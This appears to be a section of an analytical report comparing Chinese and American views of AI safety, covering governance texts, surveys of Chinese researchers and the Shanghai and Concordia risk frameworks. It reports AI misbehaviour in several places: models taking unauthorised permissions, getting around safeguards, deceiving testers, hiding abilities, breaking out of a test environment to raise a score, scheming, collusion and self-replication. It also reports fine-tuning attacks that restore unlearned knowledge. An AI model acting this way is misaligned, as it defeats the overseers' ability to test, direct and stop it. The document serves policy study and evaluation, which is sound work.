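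A 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator CAC organises, also departs from the reassuring official line. Zeng led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It describes risks to "even human survival" and proposes international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment.

Other observers attribute Chinese calm about AI to culture. They argue that the fear of machines rebelling comes from Western tradition and means little to people from other traditions. Zeng made a version of this argument in his 2020 talk on harmony between people and AI.

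Culture may affect who finds a warning persuasive, but it cannot show whether the warning is true. Yao's complaint that neural networks lack theoretical guarantees and Zheng's concern about self-improvement do not depend on stories about rebellious machines. Zeng himself now warns of extinction while still drawing on Chinese philosophy.

The cultural explanation also exaggerates how calm China is about AI risk. IT Home reports that Jensen Huang told a conference in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom, but Xue Lan and Zeng had discussed existential risk in Washington that April. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said that the Chinese public rarely discusses existential threats, but that Chinese safety researchers are "very concerned" about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Distrust of American motives explains the reaction in September better than philosophy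 does, and that distrust could fade if American conduct changed.

### If both countries slowed together

A joint slowdown would not necessarily resolve the complaint about the American lead. If both countries halved their pace, the United States would stay ahead and China would take twice as long to reach the current American level. A shared ceiling on capabilities would let China catch up by continuing to develop until it reached the ceiling, provided it could get the chips.

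Chinese observers would have much less reason to doubt the sincerity of American calls for a slowdown if American companies visibly slowed down themselves, because they could judge the companies' actions instead of guessing at their motives. The doubts would return if Washington tightened its chip controls at the same time, as Amodei proposed.

If others slowed down, Liu Shengyu would no longer have to race to keep up, but he could still object that the best models belonged to a few American companies. Xu's reason for speeding up would disappear only if American laboratories also shared their evidence of danger, because he thinks Chinese developers are unaware of the risks, and a slowdown alone would not inform them.

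CAICT's judgement that loss of control is unlikely soon does not depend on competition between countries. If CAICT is right, a joint slowdown would delay the benefits of AI in both countries to avoid a remote danger, however fairly they shared the delay. The belief that people can switch AI off does not depend on competition either, so a joint slowdown would not change it. To change either view, scientists would need evidence about how advanced models behave and whether people can still stop them.

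## Whether "safety" and "human control" mean the same in both countries

Chinese and American scientists can pool evidence about advanced models only if they are looking for the same dangers. Texts from both countries call for AI that is safe and under human control, but observers disagree about whether this amounts to a shared norm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville of China Media Project quotes this statement as an example of a belief that "deserves caution".

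### What the comparative studies counted

Researchers usually compare statements of AI principles by sorting their clauses under headings and counting how often each heading occurs. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) did this by hand for 84 documents and found eleven values, none of them in every document. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but the paper found that drafters interpreted these five in substantially different ways. Over a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, so the study is weak evidence about China.

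*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 documents, including several Chinese texts such as the Beijing AI Principles, and found eight themes. Every document dealt with fairness, 81 per cent with safety and security, and 69 per cent with human control of technology. The human control theme covered quite different demands, including a customer's right to have a person review an automated decision or to opt out of one. A bank can satisfy the demand for review by letting rejected applicants appeal to a member of staff, but this does not help people stop a system that resists them.

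For *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), Zeng Yi, Lu and Huangfu instead searched more than two dozen sets of principles for keywords on common topics, such as privacy, safety and AGI. They concluded that no set was complete, and proposed linking the sets so that each could fill gaps in the others. This method works well for finding missing topics, but a search for "control" cannot establish who is supposed to have control.

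The most direct comparison of the two countries is *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues examined more than 40 policy and company documents in their original languages, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. They found moderate or strong overlap in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. Working in the original languages matters because *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose one or write "safety/security", as ChinAI does.

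In December 2024, the Chinese institution CAICT also wrote that perceptions of AI risk were converging worldwide, based on its review of international initiatives and industry practice. Some of this agreement probably comes from people in different countries reading the same research. ChinAI notes that CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety cites a German research centre's work on ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

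TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 contain nine principles, according to SESEC's translation. Five of them (human well-being, fairness, transparency, privacy and human control) have close counterparts among the Harvard themes. This overlap shows that Chinese and Western drafters worry about similar subjects. But the Chinese principle on control, "Control Remains with Humans", doesn't specify which humans, so two governments could both accept it and still disagree about who should have control.

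### When a model is unsafe because of what it says

The main argument against convergence is that in China a model can count as unsafe because its output is uncensored. Colville bases this argument on the March 2025 standard for generative AI, which puts political content first. In the sample questions for that standard, calling for human rights can count as a threat to state power, and a public artwork can count as terrorism and extremism.

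Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model suggested some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed.

These were only a few questions, but they matter because the same companies also make safety promises. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with foreign developers. Colville points out that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the March 2025 standard, and infers that their pledge reflects the party's idea of safety, which puts political security first.

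This inference goes too far. The companies' work on the standard shows that they accept political censorship as part of *anquan*, but they could also be worried about cyberattacks or runaway systems. Colville acknowledges that some of the risks in the standard match international ones. The evidence shows that the Chinese concept is broader than the usual Western one, and that regulators enforce its political part most firmly.

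### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave an unusually full account of the security services' view in September 2026. His ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service and also polices political threats at home. Chen published the essay on 13 September, a day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. A summary on the Chinese financial site JRJ gives Chen's six categories of risk in order:

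1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in important infrastructure.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products.
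4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, and automated decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible.
6. **Warfare.** AI is becoming central to combat, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

The list does not include loss of control to an AI system. Chen mentions open-source agents whose permissions an outsider could hijack remotely, but then one person would be taking control from another. The essay does not mention human extinction either, as Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She describes Beijing's more immediate nightmare as AI helping people to "tear society apart first".

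In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He did not propose slowing AI development. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling risks set up quickly. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) also highlights one of the threats Chen listed, the threat to the political regime.

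An intelligence chief can be expected to write about enemies and spies, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of Chinese thinking in general. The next day, TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it drafted under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework does cover systems that escape human control. The CAC was therefore connected with two texts on AI *anquan*, published a day apart, that list very different dangers.

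However, the two sets of concerns do not carry equal weight. SCSP (2026), an American think tank that promotes US technological competitiveness, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the American debate is between safety and speed, while the main Chinese debate is between control and speed. It places the state security ministry and the CAC on the side of control, and the state planning agency and the industry ministry, which want companies to adopt AI quickly, on the side of speed. It acknowledges that the division is imperfect, since the industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content. China also has a community concerned with frontier risks, but SCSP judges that it has far less institutional authority than either group.

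### Whose control?

SCSP's most important question, about Xi Jinping's call to keep AI under human control, is "whose control?" A chatbot that always obeys the Chinese Communist Party is under human control in one sense, but the people using it may have no say in what it tells them.

Chinese officials have used "controllability" in several ways. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan likewise found that the leaders' stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" had long referred to national security and China's control over its own technology.

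Xi also used the word *shikong* (loss of control) in the July speech, which Arcesati calls his first known mention of this risk specifically for AI. She thinks he probably meant AI systems misbehaving, but doubts that this means he is worried about alignment in the safety researchers' sense. An essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, suggested a wider concern with preserving human judgement and power. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), *Qiushi* warned more explicitly in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

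Chinese experts may not see a need to choose between these meanings. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described the 2025 edition of TC260's framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Losing the ability to stop a powerful AI system could harm all three, so a party official who cares mainly about the first two still has a reason to prevent it. The three aims conflict when the system does what its owner wants and the owner uses it to silence people.

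American texts leave the same question open. A model is under human control if its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but the people in control are the company's staff and perhaps the government that regulates the company. The ambiguity can help diplomats. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Each side can accept this because the humans involved will be its own commanders. China's record of the meeting gives little further detail, according to jacquesthibs.

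### Two clauses compared

In the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from China's TC260, the principle on preventing loss of control calls for monitoring, warnings, emergency responses and the prevention of misuse, to ensure that AI is always under human control. A later clause describes the risk that, to complete a task, a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

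The Western clause is from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

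TC260's framework is guidance, and signatories of the European code promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, so neither clause is an outright ban. In this table, "yes" means the clause treats the situation as a danger for developers to deal with.

| Situation | Chinese clauses | Western clause |
|---|---|---|
| A model disables the script meant to shut it down | Yes | Yes |
| A model hides its abilities from testers | Yes | Yes |
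| An agent takes permissions nobody gave it, but stops when told | Yes | Probably not, since people can still stop it |
| A criminal orders a model to attack a hospital's network, and it obeys | Yes, as misuse | No, though the code covers cyberattacks elsewhere |
| A company lets a model build a more capable successor by itself | Not named, though the framework's preface urges vigilance about self-improvement | Yes |
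| A government orders an obedient model to censor its critics | No | No |
| Staff approve every decision of a model without reading it, though they could stop it | Unclear | No |

The first two rows are the best evidence of a shared norm, because they show Chinese and American specialists worrying about the same behaviours. TC260 describes real cases of both, as well as one in which a model broke out of its test environment and into outside systems to improve its score. It cites industry reports without naming the companies, but this last case closely resembles the OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026.

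The clauses in the middle rows differ in scope. The Chinese clauses cover a wider range of disobedience and include misuse, while the Western clause is more specific about how a model might escape control. Additional wording could close these gaps without requiring either side to give up a political principle.

The sixth row is a harder case because both clauses require only that people control the system, so neither protects citizens from the people in control. This may be why governments with such different politics can use similar language.

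The political meaning of *anquan* appears in other parts of the Chinese framework. TC260 lists models producing illegal information as a risk, and in China that can include forbidden political opinions. It also lists foreign export controls, because they could interrupt the supply of chips and software. Amodei presented chip controls as part of a plan for safer AI, so the same measure can count as a safety policy in Washington and an *anquan* risk in Beijing. A negotiator could agree with the Chinese clauses on loss of control without accepting those on illegal information or export controls.

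### Agreeing on a test

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, including Zeng, argued that people often underestimate how much mistrust between cultures comes from misunderstandings rather than real disagreements about values. They also argued that real disagreements need not prevent cooperation, because countries do not need common standards in every area of AI, and people can sometimes agree on a practical matter while disagreeing about the values behind it.

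For example, Chinese and American testers could measure whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen without agreeing about Taiwan. They could give the same laboratory problems to two groups of beginners, only one of which has access to the model. If that group does much better, the model is giving dangerous help. The testers would have to agree on the problems and on how large a difference is too large. They might use a harmless microbe as a substitute so that the test did not spread dangerous knowledge.

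Academics from the two countries already discuss this kind of misuse. In February 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy met the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich. The centre's report that March examined how terrorists and criminals could use AI. One chapter, by Xiao Qian, deals partly with differences in how people perceive the risk, so some disagreement remained even on this shared topic.

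Zhang Yong (2026) published an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, who co-leads AI Safety Connect, titled *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. Miailhe wants China and the United States to set common limits on loss of control and malicious misuse, starting with monitoring and responding to incidents. He also said that countries still lack a common way to classify AI risks and decide what counts as an incident. Without one, a Chinese official might report a viral deepfake of a leader while an American official reports a model that evaded its monitors, and each might think the other had reported the wrong kind of incident.

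Here too, testers could run a narrow test by ordering a model to stop in the middle of a task and counting how often it continues. Each country would decide who may give the order, which would make agreement easier but leave SCSP's question unanswered.

Regulators would also have to report the results of each test separately. If the CAC blocked a model and announced only that it had failed an *anquan* assessment, Americans could not tell whether the model had explained how to grow a virus or had criticised the party. A separate score for each danger would let them trust the finding about the virus and ignore the one about political criticism.

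Even with separate scores, cooperation on control carries a risk that cooperation on pathogens largely avoids. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon protects people in both countries, whoever governs them. A better method for making models obey could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also help a government make them repeat its propaganda. Colville cites the safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who lists AI that helps authoritarian regimes manipulate information as a catastrophic risk. Scientists who share this concern could work together on tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown order, but be more careful about sharing the training methods that make it obedient.

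## How widely the concern is shared among Chinese researchers

The best-known warnings about AI from China come from a few dozen people, and observers disagree about how many others they speak for. This matters because any joint testing would need many willing specialists there. The introduction to a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast with two Concordia AI staff, *The State of AI Safety in China*, described the Chinese AI community as "well-aware of the risks". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found concern about existential risk only among an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. MIRI's hopeful case about China in 2026 relied heavily on Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao.

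### Counting signatures

TechNode named three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed the extinction statement at its launch, or 0.8 per cent. About 25 of the 58 people who signed the first four IDAIS statements, or 43 per cent, work in China. Most of this gap probably comes from how the organisers gathered names, since IDAIS invited Chinese scientists from the start. Neither percentage measures how common the concern is among Chinese researchers, which would require a broad survey that also counted those who disagree.

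Some people who share the concern may also have reasons not to sign. A professor who signs may have to explain a foreign campaign to party officials at the university, and even outspoken people are careful about what they say. Zhang reports that Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek broke off a remark about communism in his blog post because he feared it would not pass the censors.

Other researchers have issued warnings elsewhere. In late 2023, Gao Wen wrote in two party-run newspapers that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity", according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, spoke about loss of control to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

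### Three surveys

Zeng Yi's group ran the survey that comes closest to measuring how widely Chinese researchers share the concern. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid responses to an online questionnaire from May to July 2021. They distributed it partly through their WeChat contacts. About 14 per cent of respondents were AI scholars and 15 per cent worked in AI development. The respondents included 63 experts with honours from BAAI or one of three professional societies. The survey defined "strong AI" as AI that equals people in every kind of task or surpasses them.

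In spring 2023, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, asked people in universities, industry and the general public about the pause letter. A year later, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities through online forums open only to students there. They did not limit the sample to students of AI.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
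|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, all respondents | Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? | 68% yes |
| Zeng and Sun, honoured experts | The same | 72% yes |
| Zeng and Sun, all respondents | Should strong AI be developed? | 77% yes |
| Zeng and Sun, honoured experts | The same | 79% yes |
| Zeng's centre, 2023 | Do you support a six-month pause? | 27% for models above GPT-4; a further 6% for all large models |
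| Corvino and Li, students | The same, for large-scale AI worldwide | 35% yes, 43% no |
| Corvino and Li, students | Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed |

Zeng and Sun's results suggest that the signatories' fear of extinction was not unusual among senior Chinese researchers, even before ChatGPT. But most of these experts also wanted strong AI to be built. Of the 63 experts, 44 saw an existential risk and 49 favoured development, so at least 30 must have held both views.

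One reason may be that the danger seemed distant. Only about 5 per cent of the honoured experts thought autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030, and respondents in general thought strong AI was more likely to arrive after 2050 than before. About 69 per cent of the experts also expected it to coexist harmoniously with people. Someone who held these views in 2021 might be more worried now, after five years of rapid progress.

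The survey has other weaknesses. People who receive a questionnaire from Zeng's contacts are probably more interested in the long-term future of AI than most. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could give the same answer to the question about risk as someone who put it at 50 per cent. People working in AI were less likely to see an existential risk than people in other fields, so the overall figure of 68 per cent overstates concern among the AI researchers who took part.

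The students seem far less worried, but they answered a different question. Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that strong AI exists, while Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, and only half of their students expected it ever to become more intelligent than humans. When the students chose the most worrying risk from AI, existential risk still received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

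At least 18 per cent of the students in the sample wanted a pause without agreeing that AI could threaten the human race, since twice as many supported a pause as saw such a threat. Many of the honoured experts of 2021, by contrast, saw an existential risk and still wanted development to continue. The number of people who fear extinction is therefore a poor guide to how many would accept a slowdown.

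Regulation was much more popular than a pause. About 85 per cent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 91 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey wanted compulsory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for large models used in services to society. Corvino and Li warn that support for regulation matches the government's position and that some students may have given the answer they thought was expected. The student survey was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid.

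### Comparisons with researchers abroad

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 international survey in which AI researchers put the risk of human extinction within 100 years at 14.4 per cent on average, with individual estimates ranging from almost zero to near certainty. The average combines answers from different countries, so it doesn't show whether Chinese researchers are more or less worried than their colleagues elsewhere.

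*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined why AI experts differ in their concern about catastrophe. Many of those surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and the least familiar were also the least concerned. If the same is true in China, many researchers who have never signed a safety statement may not have considered the arguments, and teaching the subject more widely might increase concern. However, concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

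Evidence about engineers at Chinese companies is mostly anecdotal. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, their staff may expect machines that can do their jobs but not ones that people cannot stop. Liu Shengyu's worries about his job and an American monopoly fit this description.

### Public opinion

The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public, but this is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post, quotes a New York Times report on a KPMG survey of 47 countries. In China, 69 per cent of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States.

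In a March 2024 poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper, 63 per cent of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control. Concordia AI cautions that over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that it is unclear what they understood by "loss of control".

A smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), points the other way. It asked 60 Chinese and 52 German participants to rate possible developments in AI over the next ten years. The average risk rating for AI that people can no longer control was 70 per cent among the Germans and 7 per cent among the Chinese. The sample is too small to establish what people in either country think, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

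### How many people work on safety

Published research is a better measure of how many Chinese scientists work on these problems. For the spring 2024 edition of its report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on the safety of large models or of AI used in science, so it missed some relevant research on smaller models.

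It found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. It then looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research. A group counted as a *key group* if at least one member was listed in one of those last places on three or more papers.

Eleven groups qualified. The October 2023 edition listed 13 under a much looser rule, so the lower number does not mean that the field shrank. One of the 11 was at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Another was at ByteDance, but its relevant researchers worked in the United States, so the count is not limited to people working in China.

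Concordia AI published its latest edition in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The April figure was nearly four times the monthly average of early 2024. Concordia identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, so it is important but does not dominate the field.

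Some of this growth may come from changes in AI research as a whole. A group that switched from testing small image classifiers for weaknesses to testing large language models would enter Concordia AI's count even if its members were no more worried than before. Total AI research has also grown, so the number of safety papers could rise without their share rising. Counts for single months can also be unusual, for instance near a conference deadline. Still, the increase is large enough that safety research in China probably does not depend on a handful of senior scientists.

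### Money and jobs

Funding is harder to measure, but Corvino and Li wrote in 2024 that funding for dedicated safety research was still weak and that the government had yet to invest heavily in it through the national science foundation. In an October 2026 essay, Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money", which he blamed on limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs.

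EconoTimes could not determine how much funding independent groups receive. Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has separated out the share for AI safety. Foreign foundations cannot easily fill the gap because they have to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through that partner's bank account.

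A young researcher who worries about loss of control therefore usually needs a job at a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company. Some who would like to work on the problem full-time probably do something else.

Company figures are hard to check. In December 2023 a senior vice-president of Ant Group, a financial technology company, said that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Concordia AI could not verify this, though it noted that Ant employees had led the writing of an international standard on testing the security of language models. "Ethics" could also include work on privacy or banned content.

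Three prominent figures have supported setting a minimum share of company staff or funding for safety: Kai-Fu Lee, Zhang Ya-Qin and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. They suggested between 10 and 20 per cent, well below the third that the Oxford signatories asked for.

### Safety research without restraint

Even exact counts of safety papers and jobs would not show whether researchers want AI development to slow down. Much safety research makes a model easier to sell. A chatbot that resists attempts to get around its safeguards will pass the internet regulator's review more easily, and a model that follows instructions well is more useful to customers. Concordia AI's count also includes research on watermarks and deepfake detection, which a scientist can do without believing that AI could escape human control. Other scientists may support restraint without publishing any safety research.

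Researchers could investigate this by surveying the senior authors in Concordia AI's database, whose names are already public. They could ask each author, anonymously, whether a developer should withhold a model that had copied itself without permission in a test, and whether the developer should stop training a more powerful one. They could then ask both questions again, supposing that American laboratories had agreed to do the same. This would distinguish authors who reject restraint altogether from those who reject it only while their competitors continue.

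## What Chinese safety research groups have built and measured

Several Chinese groups test frontier models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. Most of this work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI, Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing and CAICT. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the number of such groups is growing, but that the science of measuring safety is still immature, in China as elsewhere. Carnegie also says that CnAISDA, unlike the British and American safety institutes, does not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

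### The Shanghai framework, step by step

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. It is a procedure for getting from a possible danger to a decision about a model. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software:

1. **Identify the risk.** The company decides which dangers the model might pose. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's own guide, sorts them by where the threat comes from. Misuse comes from malicious people, loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human control, accidents from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from institutions that do not fit the technology. Criminals could use this model to attack hospitals, which would be misuse.
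2. **Set the lines.** A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as a long shutdown of many hospitals. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead there, and it serves as an early warning. To find such scenarios, the company considers the *deployment environment* (where and how people use the model), the *threat source* (who or what could cause the harm) and the *enabling capability* (what the model can do).
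3. **Test the model.** The company checks whether the model can do what the scenario requires, for instance break into a practice network without help.
4. **Place it in a zone.** A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone. If it crosses the yellow line it enters the yellow zone, and if it crosses the red line it enters the red zone.
5. **Decide what follows.** The company may release a green model in the usual way and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the company suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

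A further stage, governance, covers the committees and outside checks that should make sure the company follows the other steps.

As written, this goes further than the Chinese companies' promises of December 2024, because a bad result can stop a release or even further training. But the phrase "development and/or deployment" lets a company withhold a red-zone model from customers while continuing to train it. That would do little to reduce the risk of people losing control of a system inside the laboratory.

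*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, December 2024) takes its red lines from the five in the international IDAIS statement from Beijing. It presents the yellow line as a complement to existing company policies such as Anthropic's. Its idea that models below the yellow line need only basic testing also appears in the Venice statement.

Most of the Beijing red lines forbade abilities. The later Shanghai framework defines a red line as an outcome, so a very capable model can stay below it if few people have access and the safeguards are good. This is more practical for developers, but it also gives them more room to dispute whether a model has crossed the line.

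Western developers' policies have a similar structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, describes plans to evaluate models during training, before deployment and afterwards, with oversight from inside and outside the company. The main difference is that Western companies write such policies for their own models, while the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI wrote theirs for any developer that wants to use it.

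### When the weights are public

Controlled deployment is the main remedy for the yellow zone, but developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). Five of the authors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its models.

They want stricter thresholds for open models, because an ability that is tolerable behind a company's controls may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download and alter. Developers should therefore test both the version they plan to release and the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it. To create the second version, they would train the model further for harmful purposes or edit its weights.

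Safeguards that developers add after training rarely survive such treatment. Tse and colleagues cite research in which attackers trained a model on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered dangerous knowledge it had been made to "unlearn". They consider filtering the training data, which the London signatories also proposed, more durable because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. Even then, a user could supply the missing information through a search tool.

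The framework for open models adds a fourth factor, *societal resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a model with strong biology capabilities is less dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. So the same model can be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. This makes sense as an account of risk, but it is hard to apply to a release because the weights also reach countries without such defences.

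Developers should also work out a model's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. If a competitor has published an equally capable model, another one adds little risk. But every company can then justify a release by pointing to a rival's last one, and the total danger grows even though no single release seems to matter. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up and recommend that developers regularly review the overall trend.

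Their treatment of loss of control is less convincing. They adopt the existing red lines for it but leave it out of their analysis of how open release changes the risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. But open release rules out the complete shutdown that the Oxford signatories wanted, and developers could not recall the models that had provided the evidence.

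### Which models crossed a yellow line

The Shanghai laboratory applied the first version of the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found that none crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, nine were American and one was from the French company Mistral.

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers; finding a weakness and writing a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
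| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developers' aim while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; doing badly in tests on purpose | Most models green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge; finding errors in laboratory protocols | Most models possibly yellow |
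| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud together | No rating |

The seventh area was self-replication, where the results were similar to those for deception.

Eight of the 18 models could work through a problem at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32b, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The laboratory put some of these reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception. It also found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

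As the laboratory describes it, the test behind the green rating for uncontrolled AI research checks whether a model has a hidden aim, not whether it can build a better successor by itself, which the Beijing red line forbids and Xue Lan fears. A model with no hidden aim could therefore get a green rating and still be able to improve itself, and a company could let it do so.

The persuasion results show that the yellow zone could have little practical effect. At least ten of the 18 models were in it, but only five of the 18 were closed. At least five yellow-zone models therefore had open weights, so their developers could no longer control deployment as the framework requires.

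Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026, testing 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and revising five of the seven areas. Their reasons for repeating the exercise so soon included METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. They also cited the growing use of open models, which accounted for about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

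Some of the new results concern how models develop unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data. The researchers also studied *misevolution*, in which an agent that stores memories and builds its own tools gradually adopts unsafe shortcuts. Telling the agent to be careful gave only superficial protection.

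The group had more success with a training method that makes models harder to manipulate. It reduced the shift in a model's opinions by up to 62 per cent without harming the model's general capabilities.

In the hacking tests, models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but failed when they had to plan far ahead, and they rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. This result soon became outdated. Liu and colleagues stopped testing on 31 January 2026, and by mid-April the London signatories were describing much more capable systems.

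The models' progress towards the red lines is also harder to follow, because the overview of the 2026 update lists the tests without risk zones. The overview of the 2025 evaluation gave a zone for nearly every test.

The tests are similar to foreign ones. The Shanghai laboratory ran some of its 2025 evaluation with Inspect, software that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote and published. It took its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer and find hidden text, from a public set called CyBench. The laboratory also tests for dangers in chemistry and biology, cyberattacks and autonomy, all of which UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers. Testers in two countries who use the same software and problems can repeat each other's work and find out why their results differ.

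### Concordia AI's risk index

The Shanghai evaluations show how models performed at a particular time. Concordia AI set up the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track changes between such evaluations. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers in China and abroad. The report examined cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

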